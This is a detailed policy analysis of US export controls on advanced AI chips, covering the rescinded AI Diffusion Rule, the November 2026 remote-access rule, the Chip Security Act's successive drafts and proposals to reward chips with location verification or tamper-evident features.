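The data centre was responsible for all of these duties, including the one concerning location. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that the company that owned the chips should apply for authorisation. If another company operated them, the rule itself required both to be authorised. The guidelines mentioned chip providers only as partners in planning shipments.

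That division of labour would have caused trouble for anyone who tried to follow the suggestion about ping times. An operator can easily have a nearby server time replies from its own machines, but only a signed reply proves which chip answered, and that requires software from Nvidia or another designer. The rule did not require any designer to supply it. BIS could reasonably have hoped that customers would ask for the software once 320,000 chips depended on it, but the operators that most wanted to hide something would have had no reason to ask.

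### Rescinded in May 2025, removed in November 2026

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Under the Federal Register text, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. They had until 15 January 2026 to comply with the three sections of the guidelines on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel, which included the clause on tampering. BIS's public information page gives the same deadlines as 120 and 365 days, counted from the rule's publication rather than from the day it took effect.

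On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and said that a replacement would follow. BIS took 18 months to publish the notice. A copy of the regulations checked on 26 August 2026 still contained BIS's guidelines for data centres, with their original deadlines.

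The worldwide licence requirement remained law until BIS published an amendment, because an announcement cannot repeal a regulation. In the meantime, BIS chose not to enforce it. An exporter that sent a large order of H100s to an Indian company without a licence was relying on BIS not to change its mind. BIS could have done so, although it would have struggled to punish anyone who had relied on its announcement.

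The more practical difficulty was that exporters could not be sure which older requirements BIS still expected them to follow, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten older controls as well as adding new ones. One of these older controls, from November 2023, required a licence for advanced chips sold to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule. BIS settled the point only on 31 May 2026, in guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout, wherever the subsidiary was (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

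BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), removing the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed most of the rule but kept an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips, as well as the worldwide reach of the separate rule that brings foreign-made chips under US control.

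The data-centre programme seems to have ended too. Michael Gayed, an investment newsletter writer who went through all 30 pages of the new rule, reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) that BIS deleted the small-order exception and removed the framework for validated data centres. Rescinding the Diffusion Rule would not by itself have required removing the framework, which began with a separate rule in October 2024. On his account, data centres now need individual licences wherever a licence requirement applies. The question about ping times dates from January 2025 and applied only to a status that the Diffusion Rule created, so it should have disappeared as well.

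BIS abandoned the rule before the first twice-yearly chip count was due, so there is no evidence of how well the scheme would have worked. No operator had to show BIS how it would verify location under an enforced rule. Chipmakers learned how quickly a condition can be dropped, which affects whether they will build features to meet the next one.

### What approvals have required since May 2025

On the day it announced the rescission, BIS also published guidance on how exporters should guard against diversion. It listed warning signs, such as a customer that first appeared after the 2022 controls or a data centre that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered. The guidance covered what sellers should find out before a sale and did not ask for location checks or chip security features. Its advice on data-centre capacity was sound, but a determined buyer could present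 false leases, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did.

The Commerce Department approved chip exports to the Gulf case by case. In November 2025 it authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Its announcement did not mention location verification or any feature of the chips. The licences may still require them, since licence conditions can be kept private, but an undisclosed condition gives other buyers and chipmakers no reason to prepare for it.

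In January 2026 BIS set out public conditions for selling China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Besides the speed test, sales cap and site security already described, the conditions partly cover who will use the chips. The exporter must tell BIS how the buyer vets its own customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The exporter must also list any customers in China and certain other countries that intend to rent the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the exporter must confirm that no barred user will get access, even after the sale.

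BIS did not include a location check in these conditions, and a simple one would have achieved little. A chip sold legally to a company in Shanghai is supposed to be in China. BIS wants to know whether the Chinese military is using it, and timing-based location checks, with errors of tens or hundreds of kilometres, cannot distinguish a military data centre from a commercial one in the same region. Attestation could help an inspector confirm that a particular chip was still at the buyer's site, but it would not identify who was renting it.

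News reports in early 2026 described a draft rule for worldwide licensing, which might have let BIS attach conditions to export approvals for nearly every country. The draft never took effect. By the time the Diffusion Rule's replacement came out in November, BIS had dropped worldwide licensing and focused on a few countries and on rented computing power.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

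Before November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing without breaking the export rules, if the original purchase was lawful. BIS now disputes how far this was true of some past arrangements, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims contestable.

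Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers chips to such a data centre needs a licence if they know that the site will provide significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, less than half of what one buyer could have imported every year under the old small-order exception. BIS adds together data centres that work as a single linked system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's computing across several linked buildings.

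The duty continues after the sale, so the owner or operator of a data centre needs a licence when it starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, even if that happens two years after it bought its chips. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, and will consider other applications case by case.

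Exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers, including who ultimately owns them. None of the changes that BIS and Morrison Foerster list requires a chip to prove its location or to carry any other security feature. That is understandable for rentals, because a chip in Malaysia would pass every location check even while a Beijing company was using it. The useful evidence is in the operator's contracts and usage records.

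The second half of the rule is more relevant to location. BIS restored its earlier licence requirements for many countries, including the Gulf states, and added Brazil and four South-East Asian countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the State Department or the White House's national security staff. BIS also warned that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example through import restrictions or tighter controls on their own purchases.

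These licences concern where chips go, so a condition requiring chips to respond periodically to a landmark server would suit them well. BIS could add this condition to an individual licence without issuing another rule. The condition would cover the type of buyer that appears in the largest allegations, such as Megaspeed and Company-1 in the Supermicro case. It would not cover a US cloud company building in the same places, because the rule excludes buyers with US headquarters or a US parent. Gayed says exporters' reports on those sales are monthly and began on 1 December 2026.

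A location condition for American companies' data centres would therefore have to go into the terms of that exclusion. BIS could still add one, because it issued the rule as an interim final rule, which is in force but open to revision. It is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

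## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies ship abroad for use in data centres. Under the bill's June 2026 text, Commerce could accept an audit of the buyer's data centre as the mechanism, or a declaration from an American cloud company that it still has all its chips. A chipmaker could therefore comply without changing its products, unless Commerce required more.

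Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 as S. 1705. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, the same month. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) redrafted the whole bill in July, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version in March 2026. Three months later, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a fourth version to the annual defence bill.

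The Act would reach further than any licence condition. BIS can attach a condition only to an approval, whereas the June text covers every export of the listed chips, with or without a licence. A server sold to a German company in Germany would need a mechanism, and so would one that an American cloud company installs in Malaysia. The requirement would also apply when someone moves a chip between foreign countries or transfers it to a new user within the same country. A breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, with the same penalties.

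### From enactment to a working rule

Under the June text, Commerce would start an assessment on the day the bill became law. It would have to identify possible mechanisms, analyse their costs and recommend a set that is technically feasible, cost-effective and good for US technology leadership. It would also have to consult supply-chain companies, security and privacy specialists, and researchers.

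Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days. It would list the mechanisms it planned to propose, give a timetable for introducing them, and include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have the mechanisms.

BIS would have to propose regulations within 270 days. It does not normally have to ask for public comments, but here it would have to ask who should be subject to the requirement and how companies should share information securely. It would also have to explain how the rules would work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. A data centre in such a country might need special arrangements to pass records about its machines to a foreign regulator.

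The final rule and the requirement would both be due within one year of enactment. If the President signed the bill in late December 2026, the report would be due around July 2027, the proposed rules around September and the final rule by the end of December. Commerce would have only about three months to read the comments and finish the rule. Companies might get no transition period, since the rule and the requirement share a deadline.

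BIS has missed less binding deadlines by a wide margin. For example, it took 18 months to publish the notice rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The June text also applies the 2018 Act's exemption from ordinary administrative procedure to the new rules. That procedure includes the usual route for challenging an agency in court. An outside group therefore probably could not sue Commerce for missing a deadline, so pressure to meet it would have to come from Congress.

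Two years after enactment, Commerce would have to complete a review of stronger mechanisms, then repeat it annually for three more years. Each review would examine ways to prevent tampering, their cost, their effect on a chip's performance and whether they create new security weaknesses. Commerce would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. This estimate would be useful because a smuggler with a few hundred servers will spend much less on an attack than a government with a hundred thousand.

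Commerce could then require the stronger mechanisms within two years of completing a review, so the first of them might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

### What counts as a mechanism

The June text accepts software, firmware, hardware and physical security measures. It lists three examples and allows any other measure that Commerce finds good enough.

One example is a periodic audit or inventory at the site where the buyer has permission to keep the chips. This requires nothing from the chipmaker. Its value depends on how the inspectors work, as the Supermicro case suggests. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who compared the March 2026 text with the original bill, argues that the word "periodic" does not oblige anyone to make random or short-notice visits, which nuclear inspectors use alongside scheduled ones. Rehman is not a lawyer,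 but the point is sound, and the June text uses the same word. Commerce could address this in the final rule by requiring short-notice visits.

Commerce could also accept periodic attestations from a company. In this part of the bill, an attestation is a formal declaration that the company can account for all its chips, and it involves no cryptography. The company must be headquartered in the United States, be a subsidiary of a company that is, or be one that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce must also be satisfied that the American company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal.

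That test fits a large cloud provider that owns its data centres and runs them with its own staff, but a server maker that sells its machines could not meet it. The July 2025 redraft mentioned only control and operation. Adding repair and disposal was an improvement because it makes a missing chip harder to pass off as broken. The drafting is less careful about foreign companies, which can qualify if Commerce finds them reliable. The test of continuous control refers only to American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a reliable Japanese company, for example, would have to prove.

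The third example, ping-based location verification, is the only one that uses the chip itself. The June text specifies a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware. Nvidia's recent chips could support this method after an update.

The general category covers any mechanism or combination of mechanisms that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any other countries that Commerce adds. Video inspections or seals on server racks might qualify.

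Every mechanism only has to show whether a chip has gone illegally to one of those countries. Timing-based checks suit this requirement, but a chip could pass while the wrong company was using it. If a Malaysian buyer handed its servers to an unapproved firm across the street, a ping from Kuala Lumpur would look the same as before. The July 2025 redraft required licence holders to report credible information that a chip had gone to a different user, but the June text has no equivalent.

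Commerce could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties, depending on the risk of diversion. For example, it could accept a declaration from a US cloud company operating in Sweden but require regular pings from a new data-centre company in Malaysia. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, given how concentrated the known smuggling routes are. But Commerce could also comply with the law by accepting audits everywhere.

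### Limits on what Commerce must demand

Some of the bill's best-known limits are weaker than they look. Nothing in the June text is to be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's capability, such as geofencing or a kill switch, which would let someone disable the chip remotely. The same applies to any mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

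These clauses limit only what the bill itself tells Commerce to do. Commerce could still require the same features under other authority, and a separate clause preserves its enforcement powers under the 2018 Act. The clauses therefore give buyers no legal guarantee against kill switches, and BIS could in principle still write geofencing into an individual licence. It would face a political fight if it did, since Congress would just have made its opinion fairly clear.

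A similar clause covers location checks that need physical changes to a chip. The July 2025 redraft referred instead to a "hardware-based" location mechanism. That left it unclear whether the clause covered signal timing, which relies on a secret key stored in the hardware even when the chip needs only new software. The June wording removes this ambiguity by referring to physical changes.

The requirement would cover chips and computers under 3A090, 4A090 and several related export classification numbers, and products that do the same job. Commerce would have to keep updating the list so that it includes only products designed or marketed for data centres. Ordinary processors, network switches and gaming cards would be excluded, although some people use gaming cards for AI.

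Chips inside the United States are also exempt. A smuggler could therefore buy servers from an American reseller and ship them abroad under a false description without the servers ever having been subject to location verification. Ping timing would still help if Nvidia put the software on every chip it sold, because the software would travel with the chip. Audits and company declarations would not help, because nobody would know which site to visit.

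The requirement would apply to chips already abroad when it begins only if somebody later resold or moved them. That leaves out most of the existing stock, including chips already smuggled into China. An honest owner reselling older chips such as the A100, which lacks an on-chip root of trust, would probably have to rely on an audit.

The June text attaches the duty to the product and leaves Commerce to specify in regulations which companies must comply. A company that only manufactures chips to another company's design, as TSMC does for Nvidia, is exempt. If Commerce placed the duty on the exporter, a server maker exporting Nvidia chips would have to persuade Nvidia to supply a mechanism or find one it could operate without Nvidia's help.

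Commerce would have more power to get information from chip designers. It could keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, and could demand the necessary details from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing chips. The July 2025 redraft required those details only from companies with a licence or other authorisation. The register is optional, but Rehman would make it compulsory, which seems right because Commerce would need it to interpret a chip's failure to respond.

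Commerce could waive any of the requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing export powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips that escape the requirement and sell in sufficient volume. Commerce would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

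The 2025 drafts set a different test for waiving the requirements. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) was a discussion draft from that August, prepared for the previous year's defence bill. It let Commerce waive the requirements on seven days' notice, but only if Commerce had first issued a foreign direct product rule and that rule had not worked. Such a rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

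Commerce would struggle to justify the newer waiver at present. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that supports the bill, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire, who estimates that America's best AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He expects the ratio to reach seventeen by 2027. If that is roughly right, few buyers would switch to Chinese chips to avoid a location check or an inspection. The waiver would become more relevant if Huawei caught up or if a company in a friendly country began selling comparable chips without the requirement.

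### What changed between May 2025 and June 2026

| | May 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for basic mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What they must do | Verify location | Verify location | Verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern, as far as practicable | The same, as far as consistent with Commerce's recommendations |
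| Reports to BIS | Compulsory for licence holders with credible information | The same | Compulsory when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion | Commerce may require them |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years | Two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" | Commerce "shall" | Commerce "may" | Commerce "may" |

The changes to what Commerce must do matter more than the longer deadline. Commerce would have had to move extremely fast to write a workable rule in 180 days, and Rehman notes that the deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner.

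The 2025 versions required every covered chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location. The July redraft accepted audits and company declarations as mechanisms, so verification did not have to involve a signal to the chip. By March 2026 the committee had replaced the location requirement with one to verify whether a chip had gone illegally to a country of concern. Supporters still describe the bill in the older terms. American Compass, a conservative think tank, says it requires location verification technology, which the March and June texts list only as an option.

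The June text made the central duty depend on Commerce's own advice. Under the March text, Commerce had to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June text required this only to the extent consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's 210-day report. An administration that disliked the bill could recommend little more than audits, and the law would then require no more than that. The recommendations would have to "effectively detect diversion and smuggling", so Commerce would struggle to justify recommending nothing. But Commerce would judge what is effective, and its judgment would be hard to challenge in court.

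There is a reasonable case for the change, because members of Congress are poorly placed to choose a technical standard, and a mechanism that looks practicable when they vote may turn out to have a security flaw. The assessment gives Commerce time to check for such flaws. But Commerce would also decide how much it has to require, so the duty is a weak guarantee for anyone deciding whether to invest in the technology.

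Failure reporting may be the most serious loss. Under the 2025 text, a licence holder would have had to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip had gone missing or been tampered with, so a company could have avoided reporting by not looking for problems. The March 2026 committee text was much stronger because it would have required a report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a country of concern. The owner would have had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before the failure became reportable.

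That matters because a chip's failure to respond may be the only sign of diversion that a timing check gives. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty to report such failures, whereas the March text had "includes". If Commerce left the duty out, an exporter could run timing checks, see that 2,000 chips had stopped responding, and have no duty under the final rule to tell anyone. BIS could still ask under its power to keep a register, but it would first have to know there was a reason to ask.

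### What is left for tamper-evident hardware

The original May bill was more ambitious about hardware than the July 2025 redraft. It would have required Commerce to study ways to prevent tampering, verify what a chip was computing and change how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally. Commerce would then have had to write requirements for any additional mechanism it thought worthwhile. The redraft dropped the study of verifying computation and changing illegally acquired chips, and replaced the requirements with incentives, such as faster licensing. It also changed the purpose of the stronger mechanisms from preventing, hindering and detecting misuse to detecting diversion.

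The June text still lists methods to prevent tampering among the subjects for the two-year review. The clause on physical changes applies only to location mechanisms, so Commerce could later ask for tamper-evident hardware without contradicting it. The clause on a chip's capability might be a bigger obstacle. A chipmaker could argue that a key-erasing enclosure hinders the chip, especially if it gave false alarms, though a simple seal would not raise that problem.

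The bill may encourage seals more than any other kind of tamper evidence. They count as a physical security measure, a server maker could add them without Nvidia's help, and they would make the audits more reliable. An audit rule requiring inspectors to check numbered seals on each server would create some demand for them within the first year.

Demand for tamper-evident features in the chip itself would be much weaker. Commerce may never require them, and if it does, the first requirement might not take effect until the end of 2030. Engineers choosing features for a chip that will go on sale in 2028 or 2029 could not count on that demand. Commerce could give them more reason to expect it in its first report, for example by announcing that from a certain date it would accept pings only from chips that pass a specified tampering test. To do so, Commerce would have to show that a chip could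 pass with firmware protections alone, or rely on its older powers under the 2018 Act.

### The bill's route through Congress

The Trump administration endorsed the general idea two months after Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bills. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and two White House offices work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features to keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern. The plan did not call for a law requiring these features.

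In 2025, Huizenga tried and failed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Members of Congress try to attach other measures to this bill because it is almost certain to become law. According to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025), the final version also left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling AI chips to China. The White House had reportedly opposed that measure after Nvidia protested.

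The Chip Security Act did better in 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March. The House Armed Services Committee approved the main defence bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and Huizenga's amendment is dated 28 June. The full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The House has to adopt an amendment after a member files it, so the June text shows what Huizenga proposed, not necessarily what the House passed.

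The Senate's bill seems to have been the more important vehicle. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Banks, reported in mid-July that the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders agree in advance, would include the Chip Security Act. The amendment would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict the equipment for making them. Beijing denounced the plan within days, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

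In August, American Compass and two other conservative groups wrote to the House leaders, asking them to keep all three bills in the final legislation. Semafor, which first reported the letter, noted that the White House opposed the bills. This opposition is compatible with the Action Plan, since an administration can support a technology without wanting Congress to dictate when to require it. But it makes the clause tying the duty to Commerce's recommendations more significant, because Commerce is part of that administration and would write the recommendations.

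Tim Scott first signalled support for the measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill.

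Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same day. Huang acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs the three bills, wanted every chip that leaves the country tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". The June text would let Commerce do that for data-centre chips but would not require it to.

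When Faisal wrote on 4 December, congressional leaders expected to release the final defence bill within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the President sign it. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as directing Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that a chipmaker could still comply without a technical check on the chip. The description does not show whether negotiators kept the March or the June wording on failure reports and on Commerce's recommendations. The March wording would require Commerce to make companies report chips they cannot account for, whereas the June wording would let Commerce decide whether to do so.

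## Could easier exports reward chips that carry security features?

The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism on every covered export. BIS could instead leave the choice to chipmakers and apply looser export rules to chips with specified security features than to chips without them. This approach is called a conditional export control. Tao Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) contains the most detailed version, including draft regulations. The design is workable, but it relied on an export exception that BIS has since abolished, and BIS has never rewarded chipmakers for security features in this way.

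BIS itself raised the idea in October 2023, when it tightened its chip controls and asked for proposals to exempt chips whose hardware could limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers (January 2024), urged the Commerce Department to use advance market commitments, in which a government promises a market for a product before anyone has built it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), which Burga co-wrote, applied the same thinking to licensing. It suggested that Commerce might presume approval for chips with secure location verification going to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and refusal for chips without it. BIS already presumed approval for those countries, so the reward for including verification would have been avoiding a new restriction.

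Burga's 2025 proposal works the same way. Burga says restrictions should depend on how well a product can be protected against smuggling and misuse, and BIS should name the properties it wants even if no existing product has them. Otherwise, Burga argues, BIS has to restrict every country that smugglers might use, which costs US companies sales and encourages buyers to look for suppliers elsewhere. Burga would not use the scheme to send chips to China or Russia, because a determined government might defeat the features.

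### Two caps and a certificate

Burga proposed amending the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. In countries with a higher risk of diversion, each buyer's annual limit would fall from 26.9 million TPP to 3.2 million unless the chips had a "High Security" certificate from BIS.

Dividing each cap by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 1,980 × 8, or roughly 15,800:

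26,900,000 / 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips

3,200,000 / 15,800 ≈ 200 chips

Burga valued 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same caps allow fewer than half as many B200s.

| | Annual cap per buyer | In H100s | In B200s | Value in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified chips | 3.2 million TPP | 200 | 90 | $5 million |
| Certified chips | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | 750 | $42.5 million |

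The lower cap would have applied to buyers based in India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, and in two groups of countries that BIS had already restricted in 2023. Burga left Taiwan off the list because it is a key ally, and wanted BIS to revise the list as location checks showed which countries smuggled chips were passing through.

A smuggler could still have used shell companies to get around the lower cap, but would have needed 85 of them instead of ten to buy 17,000 H100s. Burga notes that setting one up can cost as little as a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, 85 would cost $425,000, only 0.1% of the chips' $425 million value. It would have been harder to convince exporters that these were 85 separate customers, each with somewhere to put its servers. The smuggler could also have bought certified chips up to the higher cap, but those would have stopped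 passing location checks once they reached China, so each shell company could probably have placed only one large order.

### What a certified chip would have to do

BIS would certify each chip model once, and the certificate would cover every identical chip. Burga contrasts this with an existing exception for advanced chips, which requires BIS to deal with each shipment and which both BIS and industry have found cumbersome.

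From 60 days after publication, a chip could qualify by letting the exporter and BIS check regularly, for example monthly, that it had not moved to a prohibited country. Burga gives ping times to nearby secure servers as an example. The draft text emphasises avoiding false negatives, where a chip is in a restricted country but appears not to be. That priority would favour the cautious speed-of-light bound over a statistical curve and make it harder to certify chips for places with poor connections.

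From ten months after publication, chipmakers could also qualify a chip by making it much less useful for prohibited activities, especially training large models. One method is bandwidth bottlenecking, which restricts fast communication to a set number of chips so that nobody can join thousands of them into a training cluster. Another is offline licensing, in which a chip uses up a digital permit as it works and slows down or stops when the permit runs out. Chipmakers could choose this route, the location route or both.

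Offline licensing is controversial because it resembles a kill switch. CNAS says offline licensing does not imply the power to shut down a chip at will, and it does not advocate such a power. But Burga's draft text gives "revoking an operating license" as an example of how to slow down a chip, which comes close to that power. The Chip Security Act would not direct Commerce to require anything like this. A voluntary certificate can have stricter requirements than a mandate, because a chipmaker that dislikes the feature can accept the lower cap.

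On either route, the features would have to resist tampering or reveal it, and be hard to defeat. Burga suggests that the effort needed to defeat them should grow with the number of chips, which is a good test. An attacker who has to open each chip and extract its secret key must repeat that difficult job 5,000 times for 5,000 chips, whereas one who finds a firmware flaw that unlocks them all only has to do the hard work once.

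The tampering requirement would have applied from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the 60-day date. No AI chip had strong protection against physical tampering, so BIS would have had to either accept signed firmware and attestation as sufficient or wait years to certify anything. Even the location software might have taken more than 60 days, since Avellar estimates that ping-based checks are about a year away.

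Exporters would have had to tell BIS immediately about any evidence that someone was defeating the features, and BIS could have revoked a certificate if the features no longer met the requirements. The draft does not say what would happen to chips already sold, so revocation would mainly have affected later sales. Burga also wanted exporters to report regularly on whether certified chips still complied, but left this out of the draft. BIS could have run the location checks itself, but an exporter might have argued that a chip's failure to respond was not evidence of tampering and so did not need reporting.

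### The encryption exemption of 2016

Burga's main evidence that companies respond to such offers comes from an earlier change to the rules on technical data. Sending controlled data abroad, or storing it on a foreign server, could count as an export and need a licence. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped treating these transfers as exports if the data was properly encrypted. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the data had to be unclassified and encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, using modules that complied with the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or were at least as effective. Anyone who knowingly released controlled data by handing over a key still needed the same kind of authorisation as for the data itself.

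Burga reports that consultants advised companies to meet the standard, and that all the major US cloud providers now offer and advertise services that comply with it. This shows that the exemption was useful, but not how much it changed. Cloud customers had many other reasons to want strong encryption, and the providers might have offered much the same services without BIS's exemption.

The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) gives better evidence of demand. It created a matching exemption for defence data, and the department said it had repeatedly been asked when it would follow BIS. The law firm Wiley's *U.S. State Department Opens the Door to Use Encryption Carve-Out* called the exemption a "holiday gift" to defence companies. One company or group asked for a transition period. The department replied that none was necessary because the exemption placed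 no new requirements on exporters, who could use it when their systems were ready.

Companies clearly wanted an optional security standard that let them export without a licence. But the technology they were adopting already existed and had a published standard to measure it against. The encryption case therefore offers little support for Burga's second principle, under which BIS would reward features that industry has yet to build.

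A commenter asked the State Department to extend the exemption to tokenisation, a less established technique that replaces parts of a document with random stand-ins. The department refused because there was no standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or anything comparable, to set a minimum. Tamper protection for AI chips is in a similar position. CNAS points to FIPS 140-3, a newer standard for secure processors whose four levels cover physical security among other things, but recommends that NIST first find out where such standards fall short for AI hardware.

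A stolen AI chip is also more useful to a thief than a properly encrypted file, which is useless without the key. The chip is a working computer, and the thief can take it apart at leisure. A company that encrypts its data also wants the protection to hold, whereas a smuggler who owns a chip wants the chip's protection to fail.

It is also harder to judge whether a chip is secure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that the science of designing physical defences is much less established than cryptography, and that mathematical proof is much less useful for checking them. Chip companies also rush to release products before their competitors, which tends to shorten security testing, and buyers can't easily tell. Aarne and Petrie are writing about agreements between rival states, which need stronger protection than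 a scheme aimed at resellers. But BIS would face the same problem of judging the hardware, and would have to solve it before deciding which chips deserved a higher cap.

### Who would write and run the test?

Burga recognises that BIS would struggle to specify features that do not yet exist, and therefore proposes that it state security goals and let officials judge each application, with exact formulas only for well-understood methods such as signal timing. This avoids fixing a bad specification in law, but it makes the reward less predictable. Chip designers have to commit to features years before a product goes on sale, so they would be choosing them without knowing what BIS would accept. BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its reasons for each decision and giving early opinions on designs.

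Testing would take money and expertise that BIS may not have, so Burga puts the burden of proof on the chip companies. They could hire independent evaluators, pay researchers who find flaws, and release a feature gradually to see how well it works in use. The Department of Defense and NIST would help BIS assess the results. The draft text lets "exporters" apply, but a server maker could prove little about Nvidia's firmware without Nvidia's help, so the chip designer would have to be involved.

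This is a sensible division of labour, but a company that pays for its own evaluation has an interest in the result. For their treaty scheme, Aarne and Petrie suggest giving security researchers randomly selected devices to attack. BIS could make that a condition of certification. This would stop a company from submitting specially prepared samples and let researchers it had not hired look for flaws.

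Burga thinks smugglers would struggle to defeat location checks. Taking chips offline would alert BIS. To fake a location for thousands of chips, they might have to extract a separate key from each one and time every reply precisely. Burga's stronger argument is that the scheme would do little harm even if smugglers succeeded, because certified chips would get only the cap that all chips already had. That is mostly right, although officials might watch buyers of certified chips less closely and so miss diversion they would otherwise have caught.

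BIS's limited capacity is harder to work around. Certifying each model once would take less effort than deciding on each shipment, but someone would still have to write the rule, assess applications and follow up on chips that do not respond. BIS does not seem to have solved its staffing problem since Burga wrote. A July 2026 letter to the agency, posted on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), raised concerns about its staffing and slow rulemaking, and cited a Bloomberg report on a "bureaucratic bottleneck" in AI chip exports. Slow licensing makes a certificate that bypasses the queue more valuable to exporters, but the same staff shortage would slow certification.

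### A reward needs a restriction

The larger problem was that BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after it took effect. A Malaysian company could then generally buy any number of H100s without a licence, so a certificate raising its limit from 200 to 1,700 would have been useless.

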